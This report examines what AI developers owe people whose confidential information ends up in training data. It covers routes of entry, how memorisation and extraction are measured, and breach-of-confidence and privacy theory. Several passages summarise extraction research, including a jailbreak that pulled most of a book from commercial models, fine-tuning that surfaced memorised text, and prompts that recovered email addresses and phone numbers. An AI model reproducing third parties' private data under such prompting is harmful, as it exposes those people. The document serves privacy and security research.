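# What an AI model owes the people whose confidential information it absorbed

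## How confidential information gets into a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. Developers build them from enormous collections of writing, and some of that writing contains information that someone meant to keep private, such as a customer's home address, a manufacturer's recipe or a patient's medical history. The finished model can sometimes reproduce these details for anyone who asks.

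In this report, a *third party* is a person or organisation that the confidential information is about or belongs to, and that is neither the model's user nor its developer. Most third parties never gave consent. *Absorbed information* is information that a model can reproduce or draw on because it was in the training data. Who owes a third party something, and what they owe, dep
end a good deal on how the information got into the training data and what happens to it afterwards.

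### Training, weights and prompts

Training starts with text that the developer has cut into *tokens*, short chunks such as a common word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model predicts the next token, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the token that really came next. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called *weights*, to make the right token slightly more probable. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a notice for the public, uses the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model fills the gap more or less at random. After training on a great many sentences, it favours "right", "around" or "back". A large model has billions of weights, which together determine how it responds to any input.

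Anthropic's public notice divides training into two stages. Pre-training is the long stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Post-training then makes the model useful. The model produces several answers to a request, human reviewers rate them, and further training favours the kind of answer they preferred. Post-training can include *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on chosen examples. A business can also fine-tune an existing model on its own files. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026) points out that models are more likely to memorise text that comes late in training. This matters for confidentiality because fine-tuning comes last and often uses proprietary data.

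A *prompt* is the text a user gives the model during a conversation, and it works differently. If a lawyer pastes a contract into a chat, the contract sits in that conversation as readable text, and the lawyer can delete the chat. The model uses the text to answer, but its weights do not change, and a stranger in another conversation cannot reach the contract.

If the same contract had been in the training data, it would have changed a vast number of weights by tiny amounts, and countless other documents would have changed the same weights. The model would contain no separate copy of the contract to open or redact, and everyone who used the model would be using those weights. The heading "privileged and confidential" might also have become separated from the clauses beneath it, so the model could reproduce a clause with no sign of where it came from. According to King and Saade, even developers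 find it hard to trace how a single item of data changed the weights.

Models can reproduce pieces of their training data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which researchers recovered training data from ChatGPT, including personal details. Engineers call the storing of a particular piece of training data in the weights *memorisation*, and there are several competing ways to measure it. OpenAI states that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data, and Anthropic states that its models "do not store text like a database". These statements are accurate in the sense that the weights contain no files. But OpenAI also describes removing duplicate text to reduce the risk of "repeating training data", a precaution that would be unnecessary if models could not repeat it.

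### Routes of entry

Most training text comes from the open web, and several parties usually handle it before it reaches a model. Hong and colleagues trace this process for CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. Someone uploads personal information to a website. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that takes snapshots of the web, archives the page. The dataset's curators extract image links and captions from the archive, other people download the result, and some of them train models on it. The person in the picture may not even know about the upload, since the uploader is often someone else.

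Stolen files become available to scrapers as soon as anyone copies them to an ordinary web page. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, note that developers who scrape everything have already collected material from data breaches, and King and Saade report that researchers have found US Social Security numbers and breached datasets in some training data. One person discovered their own leaked medical records in LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor, and wanted them removed. Hong and colleagues recount that one of the dataset's creators said the website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". This was literally true, because LAION-5B is a list of links, but it left the patient to pursue the website while the dataset still linked to the records.

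Taking a page down offers only limited protection. When Hong and colleagues downloaded a sample of CommonPool in April 2025, 21.4% of the image links no longer worked, but the captions were still in the table, and anyone who had downloaded the images earlier could still have them. CommonPool draws on snapshots from 2014 to 2022, so it can contain material from pages that were deleted years ago.

The scale is easiest to see with credentials, the passwords and access keys that let people and programs log in to a service. Programmers leave them in code by accident, and the code ends up in datasets. In June 2026 the company Truffle Security published a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face, the website where most open training data is kept. The scan covered 187 million files, totaling 7.6 petabytes (7.6 million gigabytes). The company found 221,303 different credentials that still worked,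 in 6,003 datasets (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). It checked that the keys were live and otherwise looked only at metadata, such as the size of the storage behind them. One key opened 393 gigabytes of personal data, which Ayrey estimates covers 3.7% of the world's population. Many others opened very little. The median MongoDB database (a common type) held 2.8 megabytes, and the databases' names suggest tutorials and side projects.

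The Stack reported that an earlier Truffle scan, this one of Common Crawl, found 11,908 keys and passwords in 400 terabytes of compressed web data. Truffle Security did not blame Common Crawl, whose archive is a snapshot of what was already public. Neither scan shows that a particular commercial model trained on these files, or that a model that did could reproduce a key. Leaked credentials are also easier to remedy than a patient's leaked diagnosis, because their owner can cancel and replace them.

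Confidential information can get into a model without theft or accident when scrapers collect details that people published for another purpose. Hong and colleagues estimate from a sample of one item in a thousand that CommonPool contains at least 136,000 images of résumés, which their owners presumably posted to find work. They also describe a high-school student who gave a news site an interview and a photograph for an article about a queer event; the picture and a caption with the student's name are now in the dataset. King and Saade describe MegaFace, a collection of more than four million face images that University of Washington researchers built partly from old Flickr photographs. *New York Times* reporters traced pictures of children in it to the people who had posted them, many of them the children's parents, and none had known the pictures were there. Anyone could technically have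 seen all these details before they were collected, but they were scattered and hard to find, which gave some protection.

Developers also buy data. Anthropic lists datasets that it purchases or obtains by agreement, including "non-public datasets obtained from businesses". Such a dataset can contain a company's internal emails and workplace messages. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, which relays reporting by Forbes, describes how SimpleClosure, a firm that winds up failed startups, helps them license these records for AI training. It handled nearly 100 such deals in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each. SimpleClosure says it strips out personally identifying information. The founders get the money, and the employees who wrote the messages and the customers and colleagues they wrote about are not parties to the sale.

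Confidential information also gets into models through users' conversations with them. King and colleagues read the May 2025 privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and that these could include uploaded files and health information. Anthropic now says it trains on chats whose users have opted in, chats that users submit as feedback, and chats it flags for breaking its rules. OpenAI lets users opt out. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, and that some of the users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. OpenAI removes usernames and filters the text for personal details, but acknowledges that some get through.

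A chatbot's training settings give no control to the people a user talks about. A woman who tells a chatbot about her brother's addiction can switch training off, but her brother, who doesn't know the setting exists, cannot. Companies can be exposed in the same way. Ayrey found a working key tied to a Brazilian lending company in training data, where it had ended up because someone pasted code into a chatbot. A public collection of chatbot conversations included the exchange, and about 18 copies of it followed.

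Developers filter their training data. OpenAI (2025) says that before training it excludes websites that aggregate personal data, removes duplicates, and uses a purpose-built tool to mask names, phone numbers and email addresses. It also says in its public notice that it does not intentionally collect data from sources it knows to be paywalled or on the dark web. Anthropic states that its crawler does not access password-protected pages and obeys the standard signal sites use to refuse crawling. Neither company promises that these measures catch everything. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that its datasets contain trillions of tokens and that some of the data may include personal information.

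These measures protect some third parties less than others. Excluding known bad sources misses a stolen file that someone has reposted on an ordinary site. A tool that looks for names and phone numbers will find nothing to mask in a chemical recipe. The two companies' notices describe no comparable filter for business secrets.

### Four invented cases

The following cases, and the people, firms and clinics in them, are made up. In each case, the material was in a model's training data, and the model can reproduce at least part of it.

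- *The address* is the home address of a private woman. Hackers took it from the customer database of an online shop, and a copy of the database ended up on the open web.
- *The process sheet* is a chemical firm's recipe for one of its products, with quantities, temperatures and the order of the steps. A former employee posted it online. The firm got it taken down after two days, but a crawler had already passed.
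- *The memo* is a leaked internal document. It shows that a firm knew its product was injuring people.
- *The clinic notes* are therapists' records of what patients told them, from a clinic whose systems hackers had breached.

The woman and the patients could be frightened, shamed or harmed. The chemical firm could lose money, and its recipe may not mention anyone. The firm behind the memo also wants secrecy, but the people it injured have an interest in disclosure. This section considers all four cases because an answer that seems obvious for the clinic notes may look wrong for the memo.

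### Keeping, disclosing, using and inferring

People say a model "has" someone's information to describe several things that can happen to that information, and a remedy for one may not affect the others.

*Keeping* means that the information stays in the weights, whether or not anyone ever asks for it. The clinic notes could stay there for as long as the model exists without any of them appearing in an answer. Some patients would object to that alone, while others would care only if the model revealed the notes.

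*Disclosing* means that the model reveals the information to someone, as when a user types the woman's name, asks where she lives, and gets the address. Developers have worked most visibly on preventing this. OpenAI, for example, fine-tunes its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive personal information even when it is available online. A refusal prevents a disclosure, but the address is still in the weights, and a differently worded request may bring it out.

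A model *uses* confidential information silently when the information shapes an answer without appearing in it. Suppose an engineer at a rival firm asks how to improve the yield of a reaction, and the model recommends a temperature range that it can supply only because of the process sheet. The answer names no firm and quotes no document, but the rival firm still benefits from the secret, and its engineer may honestly believe that the advice is general chemistry. Or suppose an employer asks for help choosing between two candidates, one of whom was a patient at the clinic, and the notes make the model's recommendation less favorable to that candidate. Neither the employer nor the candidate would see anything wrong in the text. Silent use is therefore much harder to detect than disclosure, and a rule against revealing secrets does not prevent it.

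*Inferring* means producing a fact that no training document stated. In the standard example, which predates chatbots, the retailer Target worked out from a teenager's ordinary purchases that she was pregnant. Hong and colleagues cite it to show why laws on collecting personal data have little effect on inference, since nobody collected the sensitive fact. King and Saade give the example of identifying the owner of a pseudonymous account from their posts. A wrong inference can also do harm, for instance if a model guesses someone's address and a stranger turns up at that house.

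A model that outputs a correct personal detail may have memorised it or inferred it from other data, as King and Saade observe, and the output alone does not show which. Suppose the woman once mentioned her street on a neighbourhood forum, and a local newspaper later printed a photograph of her front door with the number showing. A model might infer her address from those two sources. Removing the shop's database from the training data would stop the model from learning her entry there, but would not prevent that inference.

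## When a model can be said to hold a piece of information

A model that gives a stranger the woman's correct address may have memorised it from the shop's database, pieced it together from other sources, or made up an address that happened to be right. What anyone owes the woman could depend on which of these is true. Much of the research on telling these cases apart concerns copyrighted books, because authors have sued AI companies over them, but the methods apply to any text.

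### Memorisation and extraction

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. Memorisation concerns the model's weights, while extraction happens when someone prompts the model and it reproduces memorised text in its output. A model must have memorised a text for anyone to extract it, but it may also have memorised text that nobody manages to extract.

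*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives a more exact definition. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contains a *k*-token passage *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model produces *s* when it is prompted with *p* and picks the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data includes "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

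*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text and gives the model the first 50 (the prefix). If the model continues with the other 50 (the suffix) word for word, the passage counts as extracted. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, and a match of that length is unlikely to be a coincidence.

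This verbatim test works better for some third parties than for others. The clinic notes contain long passages, and the clinic has the originals to test with. The address is only a few tokens long, which is too short for the test. The process sheet is long enough, but a rival doesn't need its exact wording. A model that gave the right temperatures in different words would pass the test while revealing the secret.

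*Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020) reports that researchers checked 1,800 candidate outputs from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and found more than 600 that it had memorised from its training data. One contained a person's full name, phone number, email address and physical address. Many of the personal details each appeared in only one training document, though usually more than once.

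*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) found that small changes to a prompt can greatly affect how much memorized text a model reproduces. GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but it produced 824 digits when given a slightly longer prompt that also mentioned the number *e*. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a text. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) tests the effect of context systematically by keeping the prefix and suffix fixed and varying only what comes before them, which is either nothing, a related document or an unrelated one.

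### One attempt or three thousand

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. In one example, a model that always took the most probable token reproduced 36 tokens of the 50-token suffix before making an error, so the standard test would have recorded a failure. With ordinary random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix, so a user would need about six attempts on average to obtain it.

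The arithmetic is simple. If one sample yields the text with probability *q*, it misses with probability 1 − *q*. If the samples are independent, all *n* of them miss with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of getting the text at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If a single sample yields the text with probability *q* = 0.001, the probability of getting it at least once is about 10% with a hundred samples, 63% with a thousand, and 95% with three thousand.

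A *q* of 0.001 is more than a faint trace. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model that gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 87% gives the whole passage a probability of about 0.001.

The model hardly "has" this text for someone who asks once, but it does for someone who runs a program to query it overnight. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no general threshold, because the tolerable risk depends on the information. A developer might accept easy extraction of a stock phrase but not of personal data. Hayes and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the number of queries an attacker could make, which a developer can also limit.

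The danger also depends on whether the person asking can recognise the right answer. Hayes and colleagues note that people can check phone and credit card numbers by other means. Someone could also check a list of candidate addresses, and a rival firm could test several versions of a recipe in its laboratory. A stranger with a thousand different accounts of a patient's therapy usually couldn't tell which was true. The same *q* is therefore more dangerous for the address and the process sheet than for the clinic notes, though false notes could also hurt the patient.

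### Ruling out a good guess

A model can also reproduce text it was never trained on, most obviously when a prompt contains the text and asks the model to repeat it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious case. An earlier method for detecting memorisation succeeded on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and equally well on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this method could not show that it had.

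In a matched comparison, the tester runs the same procedure on training text and on similar text that the model cannot have seen, and counts a passage as memorised only if its probability is higher than the results on the unseen text would predict.

One test of this used OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. It compared 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data with 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was 1.84%, about 24% of the apparent successes. With 50-token suffixes, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate was 0.04%, which came from a single passage that turned out to overlap with the training data.

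The woman's street and house number are closer to 10 tokens than to 50, so one correct answer would not prove that the model had memorised her address. A tester would have to show that the model gives her real address a much higher probability than it gives comparable addresses.

Cooper and colleagues then tested whole books in Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They paired each of four books in its training data with a later book by the same author, and counted a passage as memorised only if the model gave it a higher probability than any 50-token passage of the later book, excluding quotations from older works. These thresholds ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21. Even 10^−21 corresponds to a probability of about 38% for each correct token, and no passage of the later books scored higher. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3%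 of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and essentially none of *Killer Instinct*. A text's presence in the training data therefore does not show that the model has memorised it.

Nobody could extract most of that text by sampling. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts for a 95% chance of success. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts, sampling could recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text *extractably memorised* only if it passes the matched comparison and a fixed procedure would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries.

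The two conditions matter for different complaints. A patient who objects to a company keeping her therapy notes in any form has a grievance as soon as the model has memorised them. The woman who fears someone coming to her home cares mainly about whether anyone can get her address out of the model. But whether the second condition is met can change after release, since a new prompt or further training can make the model much more likely to produce a text that was very improbable before.

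### What researchers have recovered

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Like any paying customer, they could send prompts and read replies but could not inspect weights or probabilities. They gave each model a short passage from the opening of a book and tried to get it to produce the rest. For two of the models, they first needed a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past safety training. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

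| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them. The measure was strict, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. As a check, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training data for all four models ended, and recovered nothing. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

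Famous books are a special case, because copies and quotations of them are all over the internet. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found a strong correlation between a book's popularity and how much of it models had memorised. A process sheet that was online for two days is much less likely to have left a recoverable copy. The Ahmed results matter to third parties mainly because they show that a refusal or an output filter can hide a very large amount of memorised text.

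Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, using the developers' own customer fine-tuning services for the first two. They then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including unbroken passages of more than 460 words. Models fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors.

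Cooper, writing alone, thinks the headline percentages are invalid because they count matches as short as five words, far below the usual 37, and because the detailed summaries may have supplied some of the matching words. Liu and colleagues' breakdown supports the complaint about length. In the tests on other authors' books, 76.6% of the words counted came from matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% from matches of 50 words or more. But the models did produce long passages, which for GPT-4o covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out text that a model memorised earlier, but disputes how much.

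In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same effect on private data, in a smaller experiment with a better control. They used names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a large collection of emails from the failed energy company. They trained a small model on the addresses and then on unrelated text, after which it produced 42 of 100 target addresses correctly. After they fine-tuned it without supplying any genuine addresses, it produced 63. When they applied the same changes to a matching model that had never seen the 100 addresses, it produced 13 both before and after, so the gain depended on the earlier exposure.

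The gains across six small models ranged from 6 to 21 addresses in 100. They shrank sharply when the researchers paired names with random strings, so the method does not work equally well on every secret. A developer who tests a model before release still cannot assume that the result will hold after a customer fine-tunes it.

Translating a prompt doesn't reliably protect people either. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English web passages that led up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle, translated them into four languages, and tested seven models with downloadable weights. Llama 3.2 3B correctly produced 329 of 4,695 email addresses from the English passages and 195 from the French ones. For phone numbers, the figures were 388 and 111 out of 3,000. GPT-J 6B, which is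 mainly an English model, dropped from 726 email addresses to 121. Rewording a passage reduced recovery of emails and handles to between a quarter and a third, even when it stayed in English. Someone who has the original document, or a close translation, therefore has a much better chance of getting the rest of it than someone who knows only the topic.

### Recall, inference and invention

The model guessed the 13 addresses in the Enron experiment that it had never seen. Company email addresses follow patterns, so anyone who knows one can often work out a colleague's. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that researchers have often mistaken such guesses for leaks. They measured how much of each email address or phone number the prompt already contained. For the largest of their three models, the average overlap was 90% for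 the email addresses it got right and 50% for those it got wrong. It often got phone numbers right when the prompt included a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When they looked only at prompts with few such clues, correct answers almost disappeared in all 32 languages.

Luo and colleagues conclude that genuine memorisation of personal data is much rarer than earlier work suggests. That may not hold generally, since their largest model has only 13 billion parameters and commercial models are likely to be larger. The Enron comparison also points to a real memory effect. Before fine-tuning, the model that had seen the addresses got 42 right, and the model that had not seen them got 13. But the objection applies to Nazare and colleagues' results, because the 200 tokens they gave as context could include a person's name or a similar clue. It applies less to the woman's home address,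 which nobody can guess from her name.

Models can also infer facts that follow no such simple pattern. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models the text of real Reddit profiles and asked for attributes such as the writer's location, income and sex. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of their top three guesses was right up to 95% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of having people do it. Anonymising the text did not prevent these inferences. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security study of one AI system, distinguishes attacks that infer a sensitive attribute from those that recover training text and those that establish only whether a record was in the training data.

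For the woman, a correct inference is as dangerous as a leak, and removing the shop's database would not prevent it.

The model may also make something up. When Nazare and colleagues prompted Llama 3.2 3B in French, 2,108 of its outputs contained a phone number, and the number was correct in 111 of them. The other 95% looked just as much like leaks, and some of them may contain the numbers of people with no connection to the case. Ahmed and colleagues saw the same thing in prose when GPT-4.1 produced scenes with the characters and events of *A Game of Thrones* in wording that George R. R. Martin never wrote.

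A memo invented by a model could be as convincing as a real one. If a journalist asks what a firm knew about its product, the model might produce a dated document with plausible names and an admission of guilt, and the firm would have to deny that the document exists. Inventing a diagnosis could likewise harm a patient as much as revealing a real one. In neither case has the model disclosed a secret, so the complaint is about falsehood rather than breach of confidence.

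### Whether a model can identify its sources

A person who learns a secret by accident can be expected to respect it only once they have reason to think it is a secret. To do the same, a model would have to distinguish recall from guesswork and have some indication of where the recalled material came from.

Some evidence suggests that models have the first ability. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which models judged, with some accuracy, whether they knew the answer to a question. But those studies did not cover where the knowledge came from. A model could be rightly confident about a reaction temperature without any sign that the figure came from a stolen process sheet.

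Researchers can also look inside the model instead of asking it. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) investigates whether a model's internal activity reveals which facts it has learned. It uses fine-tuning on chosen facts because nobody can be sure what general knowledge the model picked up earlier. It also warns that a wrong answer does not prove the knowledge is missing from the weights. Even a reliable detector of this kind would show only that the model had learned a fact, not which document it came from.

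*NanoKnow* (2026) points out that a model may recall a fact, derive it from other facts, or take it from a document in the prompt, and that a single answer can combine these. In tests on a small model with open training data, the model answered more accurately when the answer had also appeared in training, including when the prompt contained a document with the answer. Absorbed information can therefore affect an answer even when the user seems to have supplied everything needed.

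*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as "often oblivious" to where their knowledge comes from. The researchers trained a model to link the facts in each document with an identifier for that document, and then to cite the identifier when it answered. This worked on artificial data with little loss in general performance. The method would be a useful start for the memo, since a reader could see which document an accusation rested on. But an identifier does not show that a document is confidential. If the model had learned the shop's database from an ordinary website where someone had reposted it, it would cite that website.

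Outsiders can trace a model's output to its training data if that data is open. Liu and colleagues searched for the longest passages they had recovered in two public web collections totaling more than 8 trillion tokens. They found no exact match for about 61% of the passages, or for about 90% of those longer than 150 words. Yet 80 of the 81 books were in well-known pirated collections, so the researchers inferred that the models had probably trained on complete pirated copies. That is good circumstantial evidence, but Google and OpenAI have not published the data that would confirm it. The chemical firm would face the same difficulty.

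A separate system can sometimes identify the source of a model's output when the model does not. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book it had been about to reproduce. They infer that Google keeps copies of these books to compare outputs against. To filter the clinic notes in a similar way, the company would need a copy or fingerprint of them, so the clinic would have to hand over sensitive material that it wanted to keep from the company.

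Without reliable information about sources, a model has to judge from the content whether something is confidential. A therapist's account of a session is recognisably private even without its heading, and so is a home address next to a private person's name. The process sheet is harder to recognise as confidential, because a secret temperature range looks the same as one from a textbook.

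## What makes information confidential, and whether being online ends it

The words *secret*, *private* and *confidential* mean different things, though people use them almost interchangeably. Information is *secret* when few people know it. It is *private* when it concerns a person's own life, such as their health, home or relationships. It is *confidential* when someone passed it on under a restriction, whether stated or assumed.

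The woman's address is private but not very secret, since her neighbours, friends and postman know it. It was also confidential when the shop had it, because she gave it so that the shop could deliver her orders. The process sheet is secret and confidential but not private, and so is the memo, unless it discusses someone's personal life. The clinic notes are private, secret and confidential.

A leak ends secrecy if enough people read what leaked. It doesn't change what the information is about, so a diagnosis is still private after a million strangers have seen it. Whether leaked information stays confidential is less clear, and English judges have disagreed about it.

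### The three elements of breach of confidence

The usual starting point is the High Court's *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969), a dispute about a moped engine. Coco had designed the engine and spent about three months in 1967 giving drawings and other help to a company that was going to manufacture it. The company then broke off the talks and brought out its own moped, using a piston that it accepted was Coco's design. The two sides had never made a contract, so the judge, Mr Justice Megarry, had to decide what the company owed Coco without one. He said that a claim normally needs three elements:

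- The information has "the necessary quality of confidence about it".
- Someone imparted it in circumstances that created an obligation of confidence.
- The recipient used it without permission, to the detriment of the person who had communicated it.

Common knowledge does not meet the first element. But Megarry added that a person can make something confidential entirely out of public materials, if skill and ingenuity have produced something new. The process sheet could therefore qualify even if every step appears in some textbook, provided no textbook combines them in the same way.

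His test for the second element was whether a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have realised that the information was given in confidence. People who hear a secret blurted out in public have no duty to keep it confidential. He left open whether the third element always requires detriment to the person making the claim, because that person might want to protect a friend or relative without being harmed themselves.

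The second element is a problem in all four cases. The former employee learned the recipe and the therapists heard their patients in confidence, but nobody imparted anything to the AI company, whose crawler copied a page.

Lord Goff stated the duty more broadly in the *Spycatcher* case, *A.-G. v. Guardian Newspapers (No. 2)* (1990), which the House of Lords decided in 1988. He said a duty arises when confidential information comes to someone's knowledge and they have notice that it is confidential. His examples were an obviously confidential document that an electric fan blows out of a window into a crowded street, and a private diary that a passer-by picks up. The finder owes a duty even though nobody entrusted them with anything. Lord Goff also counted people as knowing what they had deliberately closed their eyes to.

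A passer-by who finds a diary can see what it is. But a company that collects trillions of tokens has read almost none of them, so it may have no notice of a particular document until someone complains.

Megarry also admitted that he was puzzled about how a law-abiding person would obey a duty not to *use* information. Suppose an engineer learns in confidence that a component works if it is made of aluminium instead of steel. The engineer might have found this out alone in a week or a year, but can't now unlearn it. Megarry thought that in commerce the duty was more likely to be not to use the information without paying for it. A model trained on the process sheet raises the same problem, because the temperature range has already affected the weights that produce every answer about that reaction.

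### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has proposed an account of privacy that does not require anyone to have confided a secret. Under her theory, *contextual integrity*, every social setting has norms about how information should move, and a flow is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) lists the five parameters that the theory uses to specify these norms: the subject, sender, recipient, type of information and *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which the information moves.

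The table applies the five parameters to the clinic notes, assuming that the hackers posted them online.

| Parameter | In the therapy session | When a crawler copies the notes | When a model reveals them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient | Whoever posted the stolen files | The developer, through the model |
| Recipient | The therapist | The developer | Any user who asks |
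| Type of information | Symptoms, fears, family troubles | The same | Whatever part the model reproduces |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | Automatic collection | On request, for any purpose |

The subject and the type of information stay the same, but the other three parameters change, and the norms of therapy don't permit the new flows. A change of recipient is not wrong in itself. If the therapist discussed the patient with a supervisor, the purpose would still be treatment, and the supervisor would also have to keep the information confidential.

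The word "public" obscures the terms on which people share information. A patient who tells her therapist about an affair is no longer keeping it secret, but she has not agreed to tell everyone.

But filling in a table doesn't settle which norms are right. Taheri and colleagues cite Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's criticism that much AI research uses the theory as a checklist and neglects the practices of actual communities, where the norms come from. Sending the memo outside the firm breaks the firm's norms, but the people the product injured could reasonably reply that those norms exist to keep them ignorant.

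### The argument that online text is already public

A developer could defend a model that answers freely like this:

1. The text was on the open web.
2. What is on the open web is public.
3. Repeating what is public wrongs nobody.
4. So the model wrongs nobody by repeating the text.

This argument has a lot in its favor. A librarian who reads aloud from an encyclopedia does nothing wrong, and a model that could never repeat anything from the web would be nearly useless. The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false.

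The first premise is true of much absorbed information but not all of it. Developers also train on purchased workplace messages and on users' chats, which were never on the open web, and a model can infer facts that no page stated. Information that was once online may also no longer be there. The process sheet was online for two days, and someone who looks for it now may find nothing, while the model may still be able to reproduce it.

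The second premise is ambiguous because "public" has two meanings. Information is public in the weak sense if anyone who knew where to look could have opened the page, and in the strong sense if people generally know it or can easily find it. Being on the web makes a text public only in the weak sense. But the third premise is plausible only in the strong sense, so the argument works only by switching from one meaning to the other. Telling a stalker the woman's address, for example, obviously wrongs her even if the address was already online in an obscure file.

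Lord Goff used "public domain" in the strong sense, to mean that information is so generally accessible that, in all the circumstances, nobody could regard it as confidential. A stolen customer database on a little-known site does not meet that standard just because the site has no password.

Information can also be accessible without being meant for the public. Winograd (2023), in *Loose-Lipped Large Language Models Spill Your Secrets*, recommends prioritizing training data that was intended for the public. That would exclude all four documents, but it is harder to apply to cases such as the résumés in CommonPool, whose owners meant them for employers.

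### Practical obscurity

The best-known judicial discussion of information that is public but hard to find is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). The FBI held "rap sheets", summaries of arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonments, on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and a press group asked for only the matters of public record in the sheet on Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman.

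The Supreme Court refused the request, even though arrests and convictions are public events that courts usually document. It reasoned that a person with public records in several courthouses can still have an interest in nobody compiling them, which it called an interest in "practical obscurity". It also noted that 47 of the 50 states substantially restricted the release of criminal-history summaries, even though the individual events were public. *Privacy Protection Under Supreme Court's Reporters Committee*, the Department of Justice's guidance for federal agencies, stresses the court's conclusion that people have a strong privacy interest in compiled, computerised information.

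The case gives a good reason to reject the second premise, because it shows that a person can still have a real interest in how hard a fact about them is to find, even when that fact is on the public record. But the case concerned an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. It does not stop a private person from visiting the courthouses and publishing what is there, and it places no duty on AI developers.

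*The Case for Online Obscurity* (2021) applies the idea to the internet. It counts information as obscure if the context lacks at least one of four things that people need to find or understand it: search visibility, unprotected access, identification and clarity. The woman's entry in the shop's database lacks search visibility if no search engine indexes the file. Clinic notes that use initials lack identification, and a process sheet full of a firm's internal abbreviations lacks clarity.

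A user can type the woman's name into a model without knowing that the database exists, and can ask it to explain the abbreviations. The model might also use details from other sources to connect the initials with a patient. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *practical obscurity* lists travel, the passage of time and poor indexing as the practical barriers to finding a record, and a model can remove all three.

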